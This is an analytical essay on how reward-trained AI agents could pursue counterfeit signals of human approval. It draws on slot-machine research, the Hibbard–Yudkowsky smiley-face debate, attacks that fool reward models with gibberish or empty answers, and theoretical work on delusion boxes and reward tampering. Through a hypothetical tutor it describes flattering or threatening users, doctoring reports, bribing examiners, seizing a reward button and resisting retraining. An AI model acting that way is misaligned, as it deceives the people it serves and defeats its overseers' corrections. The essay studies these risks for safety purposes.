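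As an alternative, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a formula in 2024 that adds a term for the value of each clip's last state, so that a program can learn a reward function and a value function from the same choices. The agent would then maximise only the reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two functions perfectly may be too difficult.

The theorems cover one artificial environment, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward models fit their definition exactly. They leave a more general theorem to future work. How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on whether trained agents get stuck this way.

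### Ladders and therapy

Some trained agents have pursued a signal instead of what it signalled. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari video games with reward models learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The reward model gave high scores for moving up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, so part of its reward may have come from near misses, which Marklund and colleagues regard as a separate problem.

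Their more practical example is a hypothetical patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who might learn to resist handwashing for one minute, then for longer periods. If a reward model learns from transcripts of good therapy, it will probably score the first short success highly, since it is a step towards recovery. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward. An AI therapist could therefore get the most reward by leading the patient through the same one-minute success repeatedly. The company would probably notice and fix this, but the AI therapist might then settle on some other intermediate step.

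Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If the designers want an agent to shut itself down, and the reward model gives some credit for each step toward shutdown, the agent could earn the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

Human reactions seem especially likely to cause conflation, because people react to what they expect as well as to what they have received. A pupil learning Spanish may smile when a difficult rule starts to make sense, long before they can use it in conversation. A tutor rewarded for each smile might introduce a new rule every day, to produce more of these moments, and never practise the old ones. The smiles would be sincere, and each would indicate some real progress, but the pupil might never learn to speak the language.

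### Loops of praise

Before reward models became common, people who trained agents directly with praise and punishment ran into similar trouble. In 2015, Knox and Stone linked this to trainers' tendency to give more praise than punishment. If reaching the goal ends the session, and so the praise, an agent that counts future praise can earn more reward by circling near the goal, as long as each circle brings more praise than punishment.

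Even a trainer who gives as much punishment as praise can cause loops if the agent misunderstands what the praise means. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Mark Ho and others found that people's feedback often reflects how good an act is compared with the best one available. For example, a trainer may praise a dog for stepping onto the right path although nothing good has happened yet. When the researchers treated such feedback as reward, an agent could stay in states that had no reward of their own. Ho and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. On this view, trainers use praise to show the learner which way to go, so a learner that understands this has no reason to go back to be praised again.

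The jackpot pigeons gave up about 44% of their food but still got some, because the light came on only when food was about to follow. An agent at the top of a ladder gets the signal without reaching the goal. A human trainer who watched the agent go round in circles would probably become impatient and stop praising it, but a reward model trained on that person's earlier praise would keep giving the same score for each loop, unless its training data included people reacting to loops.

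## Counterfeit reactions

The signals that the pigeons overvalued were accurate, since food did follow the jackpot light. But a signal can also appear without the event that normally produces it.

Normally, the Spanish tutor's pupil learns something, notices the progress, feels pleased and smiles. A *counterfeit reaction* is a smile, or an imitation of one, that appears without this process. Because the definition depends on the cause, a counterfeit can look exactly like a real smile. A rough test is whether the smile would have appeared even if the pupil had learned nothing.

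### Four counterfeit smiles

| What happens | Faked link | Who might do it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synthetic smile replaces the pupil's face in the video feed | The sensor | The tutor, or a pupil who wants to leave the room | A second camera |
| The pupil smiles because of a threat | The visible reaction | The tutor, or a parent who wants good reports | A private talk with the pupil |
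| A drug makes the pupil cheerful | The feelings | The pupil, or an agent with far more power than a tutor | A blood test |
| The pupil smiles after hearing, wrongly, that she is improving | The beliefs | The tutor, or a faulty marking program | A Spanish test |

With the synthetic image, no one actually smiles. The threatened pupil does smile, but out of fear. The drugged pupil is pleased, but not about Spanish. The misinformed pupil is pleased about her Spanish because of a false belief, and everything after that belief works normally. She can't expose the counterfeit, because she doesn't know the belief is false. A better face reader would detect the synthetic image and perhaps the fear, but it would still correctly report that the other two pupils are happy. Improving the sensor and the reward model therefore helps only against counterfeits that enter late in the feedback channel.

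The effect of a counterfeit reaction depends on who does the faking. If a pupil plays a fake video and leaves the room, the tutor gets reward for whatever it is doing, which makes its learning worse but doesn't favour any particular trick. If the tutor's own false praise produced the smile, the algorithm strengthens false praise, whether the praise was a lie or an honest mistake.

Some cases are less clear. A threatened pupil's smile is counterfeit even if she has also learned something, because the threat would have produced it anyway. A depressed pupil on medication may start to smile at progress that would not have made her smile before, and her smile is genuine because it still depends on the progress. A smile at a joke is harder to classify, because it would have appeared without any learning but nobody has faked it. The mistake is to count amusement as evidence of learning. People smile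 for many reasons, so a smile is counterfeit only relative to what the designers take it to indicate.

### Losses disguised as wins

Slot machines provide good evidence of how people respond to a counterfeit signal. A modern machine lets a player bet on several lines at once, for example 10 cents on each of nine lines. If one line pays 40 cents, the player has lost 50 cents, but the machine plays music and animates the symbols much as it would for a real win. After a full loss, it goes quiet. Researchers call the partial loss a *loss disguised as a win*.

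*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 96 gamblers, most recruited at the entrance to a slots venue in Ontario, played a realistic simulator. Each gambler played 200 spins with sound and 200 without, in varying order. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, so that each block contained 144 full losses, 28 wins and 28 disguised losses. Half the celebrations therefore marked a loss. The animations stayed on in both blocks, and counters showed the bet and the return on every spin.

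The researchers recorded players' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats slightly. They also asked players to estimate how often they had won more than they bet. Sound increased arousal and led players to overestimate how often they won, and most preferred playing with sound. But the experiment added sound to real wins as well as disguised losses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the disguise.

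*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) describes earlier experiments on disguised losses, which are spins that return some money but less than the bet. In one, skin conductance rose after disguised losses as it did after wins, but not after full losses. In another, people played 250 spins at 1 cent each on a single line and 250 spins at 20 cents each on several lines. A return of 2 cents was a gain of 1 cent in the first game and a loss of 18 cents in the second. People usually wait longer before the next spin after a bigger win, and they waited equally long after this gain and this loss. They overestimated their wins only in the game with several lines.

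In a third experiment, researchers tried to remove the illusion. One group played a standard game. Muting the disguised losses for a second group made little difference, perhaps because the animations continued. A third group heard a "raspberry" sound after every loss, disguised or not. This group overestimated its wins significantly less than the first, and more of its members recognised disguised losses as losses.

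Scarfe and colleagues then tested whether the negative sound also changed how people played. They gave 73 students 200 spins with the usual sounds and 200 with a negative sound after every loss. With the negative sound, the students' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after full losses. The students also estimated fewer wins, but only if they played the negative-sound version second. The researchers found similar effects in another experiment that used the negative sound only for disguised losses. Contradicting the false signal seems to work better than removing it, but the correction was still incomplete.

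A counterfeit may also lose its effect if it becomes too common. Scarfe and colleagues mention a study in which high-risk gamblers could keep playing for as long as they liked after 100 spins. They played longest when a moderate number of those spins, rather than few or many, had been disguised losses. The researchers who ran the study suggest that players notice the celebrations are misleading when there are too many of them.

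*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 studies of disguised losses and found that players who saw more of them generally overestimated their wins. Nine of the 11 studies came from Canada, so the finding probably rests on a few laboratories. The review also covers near misses, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. A near miss can be a sign of skill in darts, but on a slot machine it doesn't help predict the next spin, and some machines produce near misses much more often than chance would. Nine studies found that near misses affected people's motivation to play or how long they kept playing. Several found that players disliked near misses, so a false sign of progress can apparently keep people playing even when it doesn't please them.

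In all these cases the machine's designers create the false signals, the casino profits, and the player is deceived. Players sometimes add to the deception unknowingly. Many bet the minimum amount on the maximum number of lines, which produces more disguised losses but doesn't change the share of their money that the machine returns. The misinformed pupil is much like these players, while the tutor is closer to the casino because it gains from the false signal. The gambling studies can't show whether a learner would counterfeit its own reward.

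### Happiness as a machine's reward

The best-known dispute about counterfeit reactions in AI began with a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines an innate emotion instead, "unconditional love for all humans". Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, as the source of their reward. Hibbard also suggested rewarding predictions of future happiness and measures such as health, and warned that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for letting unhappy people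 die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in a 2003 email, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply. Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that made people happy would satisfy this reward, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard answered that this described a crude reflex rather than intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, predicts the long-term effects of its behaviour, and would learn that people are happy with a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when addicted to drugs. As an example, he said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

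This answer explains how the machine would come to understand people, but that understanding wouldn't change what earns reward, just as a tutor's recognizing that a smile is only polite wouldn't change what earns the tutor reward. Hibbard's example works because he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice.

### Tiny smiley faces

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted the 2001 proposal. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) reproduces the chapter's central question: if a powerful AI had such a recogniser hard-wired, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The worry was that the recogniser might class a picture of a smile with a smiling person, and pictures are much easier to produce in large numbers.

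Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smiley faces. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky's answer was that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. In an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky imagined training data with three smiles marked as positive, and dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as negative. At least two rules fit these examples perfectly:

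- count smiling people
- count anything shaped like a smile

A superintelligence could easily tell a person from a molecular smiley face. But the training examples don't determine which rule it has learned, and no amount of computing power can supply information the examples lack. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

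Timing makes the problem worse. In an earlier reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have a chance to mark them as wrong. By the time it could make them, the enormous number of smiley faces would far outweigh its designers' frowns.

Hibbard had already changed the design in a 2004 paper. He replaced the fixed recogniser with a set of processes that would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgements. A second set would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded according to the happiness that the first set recognised. This resembles the two levels in Silver and Sutton's later proposal. In his last reply, Hibbard argued that people agree well enough about categories to understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with them would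 learn to classify as they do. Some cases would be borderline, but people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't human.

Yudkowsky thought the new design, which rewarded the AI for human agreement, only moved the problem to how the AI classifies agreement. Unless the AI already classified agreement as people intended, it could build tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" and count that as agreement.

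Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 proposal, in which simple machines learn to recognise happiness and the complex machine merely receives the result. The complex machine could therefore be brilliant while its source of reward remained crude. The charge is stronger against the 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning and people can correct it. But those corrections are also human reactions, so the AI could counterfeit them.

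### Hibbard's change of view

In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky added an argument that doesn't depend on the AI misrecognising smiles. Suppose the AI's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Those smiles are a more extreme version of the smile under threat, and a perfect recogniser of smiles would accept them.

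A recogniser of happiness might reject the wired faces, but it would have to accept a drug that made people truly happy. Hibbard conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that the AI would change people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, but thought this admission made it moot.

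In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposed a replacement in which the AI would first learn a model of each person's values, then judge possible futures by the values people held at the start. Suppose a tutor makes a pupil perfectly content to know no Spanish. The lessons are a success by the pupil's later values but a failure by the values the pupil had when enrolling. Hibbard's proposal uses the earlier values, so the tutor gains nothing by changing what the pupil values.

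The two men were partly arguing about different stages of the feedback channel. Tiny smiley faces rely on an error in the recogniser, and Hibbard never accepted that a superintelligent recogniser would make that error. Drugging or altering people changes the feelings themselves, so a better recogniser doesn't help.

### How gibberish earns a high score

Nobody can yet test a recogniser as capable as the one Hibbard had in mind, but reward models for language already meet part of his description. Developers train them to agree with human judgements, and the best ones do so very well on ordinary text. Researchers can check whether they also agree with people about something as obvious as a smiley face.

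Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model writes an answer to a user's question.
2. A fixed substitution replaces each word or word fragment with another, which turns the answer into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish.
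4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the next score is higher.

The attack requires only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals. The researchers trained the attacker on 10,000 questions and tested it on 100 others, with eight answers to each. They tried two substitutions, interpreting the attacker's output with another model's vocabulary and randomly shuffling a shared vocabulary.

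| Answers | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 17.5 | – |
| Random word fragments | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, other vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

The reward model gave random fragments a low score, so strange text alone doesn't explain its errors. It scores most gibberish low, but a search can find exceptions. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a model can agree with people on ordinary examples and still disagree with them elsewhere, even where people are unanimous.

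The attack's setup also made counterfeits unusually likely. The substitution made the search start from gibberish, and the researchers left out the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model. An ordinary chatbot starts with sensible answers, so it is less likely to end up with text like this.

Counterfeits can also arise without an attacker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one in a failed training run. A language model was learning to answer questions. A second model, the judge, compared each answer with a correct one and replied YES or NO, and each YES earned a reward of 1. The first model's answers shrank to a few words such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept replying YES.

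Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a lone colon, on several judges and five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
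| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The same 7B model, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added counterexamples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how it handled empty ones. Larger judges weren't reliably better either. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but it hardly agreed with people at all. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with people and accepted few empty answers, but the 32 and 72 billion parameter models accepted more. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote reduced the 72B model's average error rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

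Reward models can also fail on text that isn't nonsense. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply in both small and large models when researchers reworded or otherwise transformed the text. Of seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original text lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Two results give some support to Hibbard's hope that a recogniser could go on learning. Zhao and colleagues trained the judge in the last row of the table on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences that contained no real answer, all marked NO. The judge learned to reject nearly all of the ten test answers, even though none of them matched the added sentences. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training, which had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The reWordBench researchers similarly found that training a reward model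 to cope with paraphrases made it more robust to other changes.

Retraining works best when someone has seen the counterfeit, or something like it, and recognised it as fake. A lone colon is easy to recognise as an empty answer. The misinformed pupil's smile would be much harder to label correctly, because neither the video nor the pupil's account of the lesson would show anything wrong.

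## Would the agent manipulate its own feedback?

Most of the counterfeits so far, such as disguised losses, came from someone other than the learner. An agent that learned to produce counterfeits for itself would be harder to deal with, because each success would strengthen the habit. The argument that an agent rewarded for human reactions would do this has five premises:

1. The reward depends on reactions as the reward model reads them, not on whether people benefit.
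2. Some acts improve the reading without bringing the benefit.
3. Training or planning will lead the agent to such acts.
4. The agent will come to pursue the signal instead of the benefit.
5. People will correct the agent too late, or the agent will be able to influence the correction.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to predict that a tutor could learn to flatter through trial and error alone. Premises 4 and 5 concern a more serious possibility, that an agent would deliberately stop people from correcting it so that it keeps getting smiles. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward. If so, safe AI with very general abilities may require an approach other than reinforcement learning.

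### Exams are readings too

Premise 1 is true of the Spanish tutor by design. The natural objection is that designers could choose a better reward, such as the exam results Silver and Sutton suggest.

Steven Byrnes (2025) answers in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent can also influence such measurements. If a fitness assistant's reward counts steps, the assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, it could drug the user. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could steal money in case it proved useful, and bribe or threaten whoever runs the final exam.

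So premise 1 holds for any reward that a machine computes from measurements of the world. But some measurements are much harder to fake than others. A chatbot can get a smile with one sentence, while changing the result of an outside exam would take access to people or computers that a tutor normally lacks. How much premise 1 matters therefore depends on what the agent has access to.

### What flattery is worth

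Some invented numbers for the tutor show how this works. Honest teaching gets a smile on 60% of days and adds 10 exam points a month. Flattery gets a smile on 90% of days and adds 2 points. A month has 30 days, each day with a smile earns 1 unit of reward, and each exam point earns w units. The average reward per day is

- for teaching: 0.6 + 10w/30
- for flattery: 0.9 + 2w/30

The two are equal when w, the value of an exam point, is 1.125. If w is lower, or if the designers leave exams out, flattery yields more reward.

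One objection to premise 2 is that flattery wears off. Suppose the pupil sees through it after three months and from then on smiles on only 30% of days. Over six months flattery averages 60%, the same as teaching, and over a longer course it does worse even if exams don't count. A tutor that optimizes for long-term reward would therefore have a reason to teach. This objection applies to long courses with observant pupils, but not if pupils leave after two months or have no way to find out how little they have learned.

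Exam points seem to solve the problem, as long as the tutor can't influence the report. Suppose that it can, and that the highest result the report can show is 12 points a month. "Doctoring" the report needn't involve bribery. The tutor might drill the pupil on leaked questions, or talk a teacher into marking generously. The monthly figures are then:

| Policy | Smiles | Points learned | Points reported | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 | Reward if w = 10 |
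|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 18 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 38 | 118 |
| Flattery | 27 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 31 | 47 |
| Teaching, doctored report | 18 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 138 |
| Flattery, doctored report | 27 | 2 | 12 | 39 | 51 | 147 |

With an honest report, raising w from 1 to 2 makes teaching the better policy. With a doctored report, flattery is better for every w, because the report shows 12 points under either policy and only the smiles differ. Raising w even increases the incentive to flatter and doctor the report, since that combination beats teaching with an honest report by 9 + 2w.

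### Stumbling on a shortcut or planning one

The tutor can easily learn to flatter through trial and error. If it happens to flatter in one exchange out of 100, it will do so about 100 times in 10,000 exchanges, and each smile makes the next compliment more likely. But if it would ordinarily bribe an examiner only once in a billion exchanges, it will almost certainly never do so during training, so the algorithm can't reinforce bribery.

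This is a good objection to premise 3. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the best policy, but they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every act in every state. No real agent can do that, and a robot that tried would soon wreck itself. The objection seems right about drastic manipulation by a simple learner.

An agent that plans can predict the results of an act without trying it. Silver and Sutton want future agents to plan with a world model, a learned program that predicts the consequences of each act, including the reward. In their example, a health assistant predicts how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect the user's heart rate, sleep and next messages. A tutor with a similar model could predict that a compliment would make a student smile, even if it had never given that compliment.

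An agent wouldn't necessarily need much practice to manipulate its feedback. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, notes that people reached the moon without millions of practice attempts, and that one delicious meal is enough to make someone plan a return to the restaurant. Early punishment wouldn't necessarily rule out manipulation either. A chess program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still finds the rare queen sacrifice that wins.

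### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal planners would do if they could control their own observations. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed. No real computer could run AIXI. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world, which can change anything the agent observes, including its reward. The agent writes the box's program, and until it does, the box passes everything through unchanged.

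An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Then, on average per step,

- using the box earns more than P × 1
- leaving it alone earns less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

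The second line generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward if there is no box. Even so, the agent uses the box no later than when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

A tutor that earned 0.6 per step from honest teaching would use the box by the time it was 71% sure that it worked. At 0.9 per step, it would do so by the time it was 91% sure. A higher reward for honest teaching therefore delays the switch, but the agent will still make it once it is confident enough in the box.

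Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't maximise reward. One pursues a goal that it recognises from its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If faking the right observations with the box takes three steps and earning them takes ten, this agent prefers the box once it sees more than a 1/128 chance that the box will work. Another agent tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the outside world.

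These results rest on strong assumptions: the agent has already explored its surroundings, nothing in the outside world can read the box's program, and at this stage the agent can't be harmed or changed. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. They also define the reward-maximising agent as one that plans for the reward it observes, so the result assumes premise 4.

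### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to infer what people want from its rewards. The paper argues that the agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is meant to represent.

In the tutor's case, two hypotheses fit everything that happened in training:

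- the reward is high when the pupil is satisfied
- the reward is high when a high number arrives from the scoring program

Suppose the tutor tests the two hypotheses by sending itself a high number while the pupil is unhappy. If the first hypothesis were true, the reward would be low. But the reward is the number that arrives, so the test favours the second. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied people. An agent that takes this idea seriously has a reason to intervene in its own reward.

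The conclusion assumes that the agent is at least about as good as people at thinking up hypotheses and has a wide enough choice of actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the second assumption fails for an AI restricted to a few simple actions, though internet access could open up many complex ones. The conclusion also assumes that an advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any game it can win, which here means a struggle with people over the reward. The argument would also fail if the agent had a strong built-in bias towards the interpretation of reward that people intended, or if it considered the test too risky to try.

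If the assumptions hold, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In the same article, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions. Many existing systems avoid at least one. A tutor that can only write text in one app doesn't have a wide choice of actions, but an assistant with email, a browser and a bank card comes much closer to having one.

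### Does reward become the goal?

Premise 4 is the most disputed. The case against it starts from the fact that reward strengthens whatever led up to it during training, which doesn't have to include any thought of reward. Suppose the tutor earns reward whenever it clears up a misunderstanding. The algorithm strengthens the steps that led to that, like noticing a wrong verb ending and picking a clearer example. The trained tutor might know that it could write its own score but have no inclination to do so, because training never strengthened that inclination.

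Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as much for anything that always accompanied the reward, which here includes clearing up misunderstandings. Selection for reward therefore doesn't help settle whether the agent would manipulate its feedback. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care about many other things.

An agent like this might even deliberately avoid the shortcut of writing its own reward. If it wants to clear up misunderstandings, it can foresee that taking the shortcut would train it to want something else. Byrnes compares this to the many people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent that edits its own rewards to protect its current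 goals is hard for its programmers to predict, whatever those goals are.

The objection is strongest against algorithms that only adjust an agent's habits. It is weaker against an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, such as Ring and Orseau's. Language models complicate the objection further because their training before reinforcement learning includes a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen an existing line of thought like "what would score well here?"

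### A button on the wall

Byrnes describes a case in which he expects an agent to end up wanting something very close to its reward. A person gives the reward by pressing a button on a wall. The agent is a hypothetical "brain-like" one that plans with a world model and judges its plans with a learned value function. It should come to want the button pressed if the following conditions hold:

- It already understands the world fairly well, for example from watching videos.
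- It has experienced a few presses, since hearing about the button isn't enough.
- It sees each press just before the reward arrives.
- Its other sources of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, are too weak to compete.

The agent learns to value the sight of the button being pressed, much as an animal learns to value a click that comes before food. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug.

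People could get a lot of work out of an agent that wants its reward button pressed. In Byrnes's example, they give it an account containing $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion. They also wait a year before pressing, to check for crimes and other "funny business". The agent would cooperate for as long as that was its best way to get the button pressed. Byrnes nevertheless calls this a terrible plan, because the agent might become able to seize the button or brainwash its owner, which would work better than cooperating.

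One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting the button. Human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one, and an agent might come to see the button as foreign to its other goals. Byrnes answered that people resist a drug because they have many competing drives, which is why the plan requires removing the agent's other drives first. As for looking for a better drug, he said an agent that tried some other red button would get no reward and lose interest.

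That answer also shows how special the case is, since few designers would deliberately remove everything else an agent cares about. The tutor does meet the visibility condition, however. If it watches the pupil's face to teach, it sees the smile just before the reward arrives, so the smile is as visible as the button. Byrnes also considers a hidden version, in which people pause the agent after it sends an email, read and score the email, and then restart the agent. The agent would then associate the reward with sending a good email, because it sees nobody press anything. Byrnes still expects this agent to seek power. Scores from paid annotators resemble the hidden version more than smiles do.

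The two sides agree on more than it first appears. Both expect training to strengthen whatever regularly came before the reward, and they differ over what that will be. For the tutor there are at least three candidates, and they lead to different behaviour once the shortcuts are within reach:

| What the tutor comes to pursue | Would it flatter? | Would it threaten the pupil into smiling? | Would it feed a synthetic smile to the camera? |
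|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil's learning | No | No | No |
| Smiles on the pupil's face | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reward itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Premise 4 therefore doesn't require an agent that wants reward. A tutor that wanted smiles would leave the camera alone but would still manipulate the pupil.

Further training tends to move an agent down the table, because its value function keeps adjusting to the reward. Byrnes describes two situations in which this adjustment fails. The agent may avoid an act, as people avoid the drug, and so never experience the reward. Or it may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, before the next adjustment can prevent it. Avoidance could keep a tutor well-meaning, but designers can't rely on it when the act is as ordinary as giving a compliment.

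### Would distress signals stop it?

Silver and Sutton's main answer concerns premise 5. They expect people to notice when a reward is going wrong and change it by trial and error, much as people change the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. An agent could also recognise that its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and adapt.

Byrnes quotes Silver making the same case on Google DeepMind's podcast. Silver discussed the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. He then imagined an AI whose overall goal was human well-being and which understood people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". He said this AI would change the combination of things it was optimising once the paperclips began to distress people.

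Neither Silver nor Sutton presents this as a full solution. Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. In their essay, the two offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. They also suggest that the time needed for physical experiments could slow an AI's self-improvement. The question has become more practical since then, because Silver is now a cofounder of Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) describes the company's recruitment in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*.

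Silver's proposal would work against many honest mistakes, such as drilling a child until the child cries. Byrnes objects that it assumes the signals stay reliable. An agent rewarded for more happiness signals and fewer distress signals could force people to give the signals it is rewarded for, or modify people so that they give them willingly.

A correction can fail even when the agent uses no force. A misinformed pupil isn't distressed, because she believes she is doing well. Flattery and false praise produce the signals that lead the system to continue.

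### Choosing among bad rewards

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their design is more sophisticated than this, because an outer level keeps adjusting the reward. He imagines a version in which the outer level sets weights on 100 measurements, including the user's body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every combination of weights leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

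The tutor example is a small version of the same problem, with w as the only weight. When the exam report is honest, any w above 1.125 makes teaching the best policy, and an outer level could find such a value. When the tutor can doctor the report, no value of w makes teaching the best policy. The outer level would also get little feedback pushing it to keep searching, because it adjusts w to satisfy the pupil, who is already smiling and whose reported marks are excellent.

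Byrnes's reply is open to challenge because it depends on every option being bad, which isn't true in the example of a tutor that can't reach the exam. Designers could add measurements that the agent can't influence, and this might work for years against a limited agent. But Byrnes is talking about agents capable enough to influence any measurement that people can write into a reward function. He invites Silver to write down a reward function for human well-being and offers to show how an agent could exploit it.

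He accepts that correcting agents works well at present. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off, change the reward and try again. His example is a boat in the video game Coast Runners that earned points by spinning in circles, which designers could fix by rewarding progress along the course. He expected companies to correct the dishonesty of 2025's language models in much the same way. He thinks correction stops working when an agent can foresee it and plan around it, as someone packs a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed. Early failed attempts at deception might serve as a warning, but he expects developers to suppress the symptom and carry on.

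The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper gives a formal reason to expect such planning. It considers an agent whose program the outside world can read and rewrite. An agent with a delusion box can give itself full reward forever, so it can lose reward only if the program that does this is changed. Retraining the tutor would be such a change. Ring and Orseau analyse a simplified case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. They show that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own program. The result is for an ideal agent that already controls its reward, so we can infer little from it about a tutor that merely flatters.

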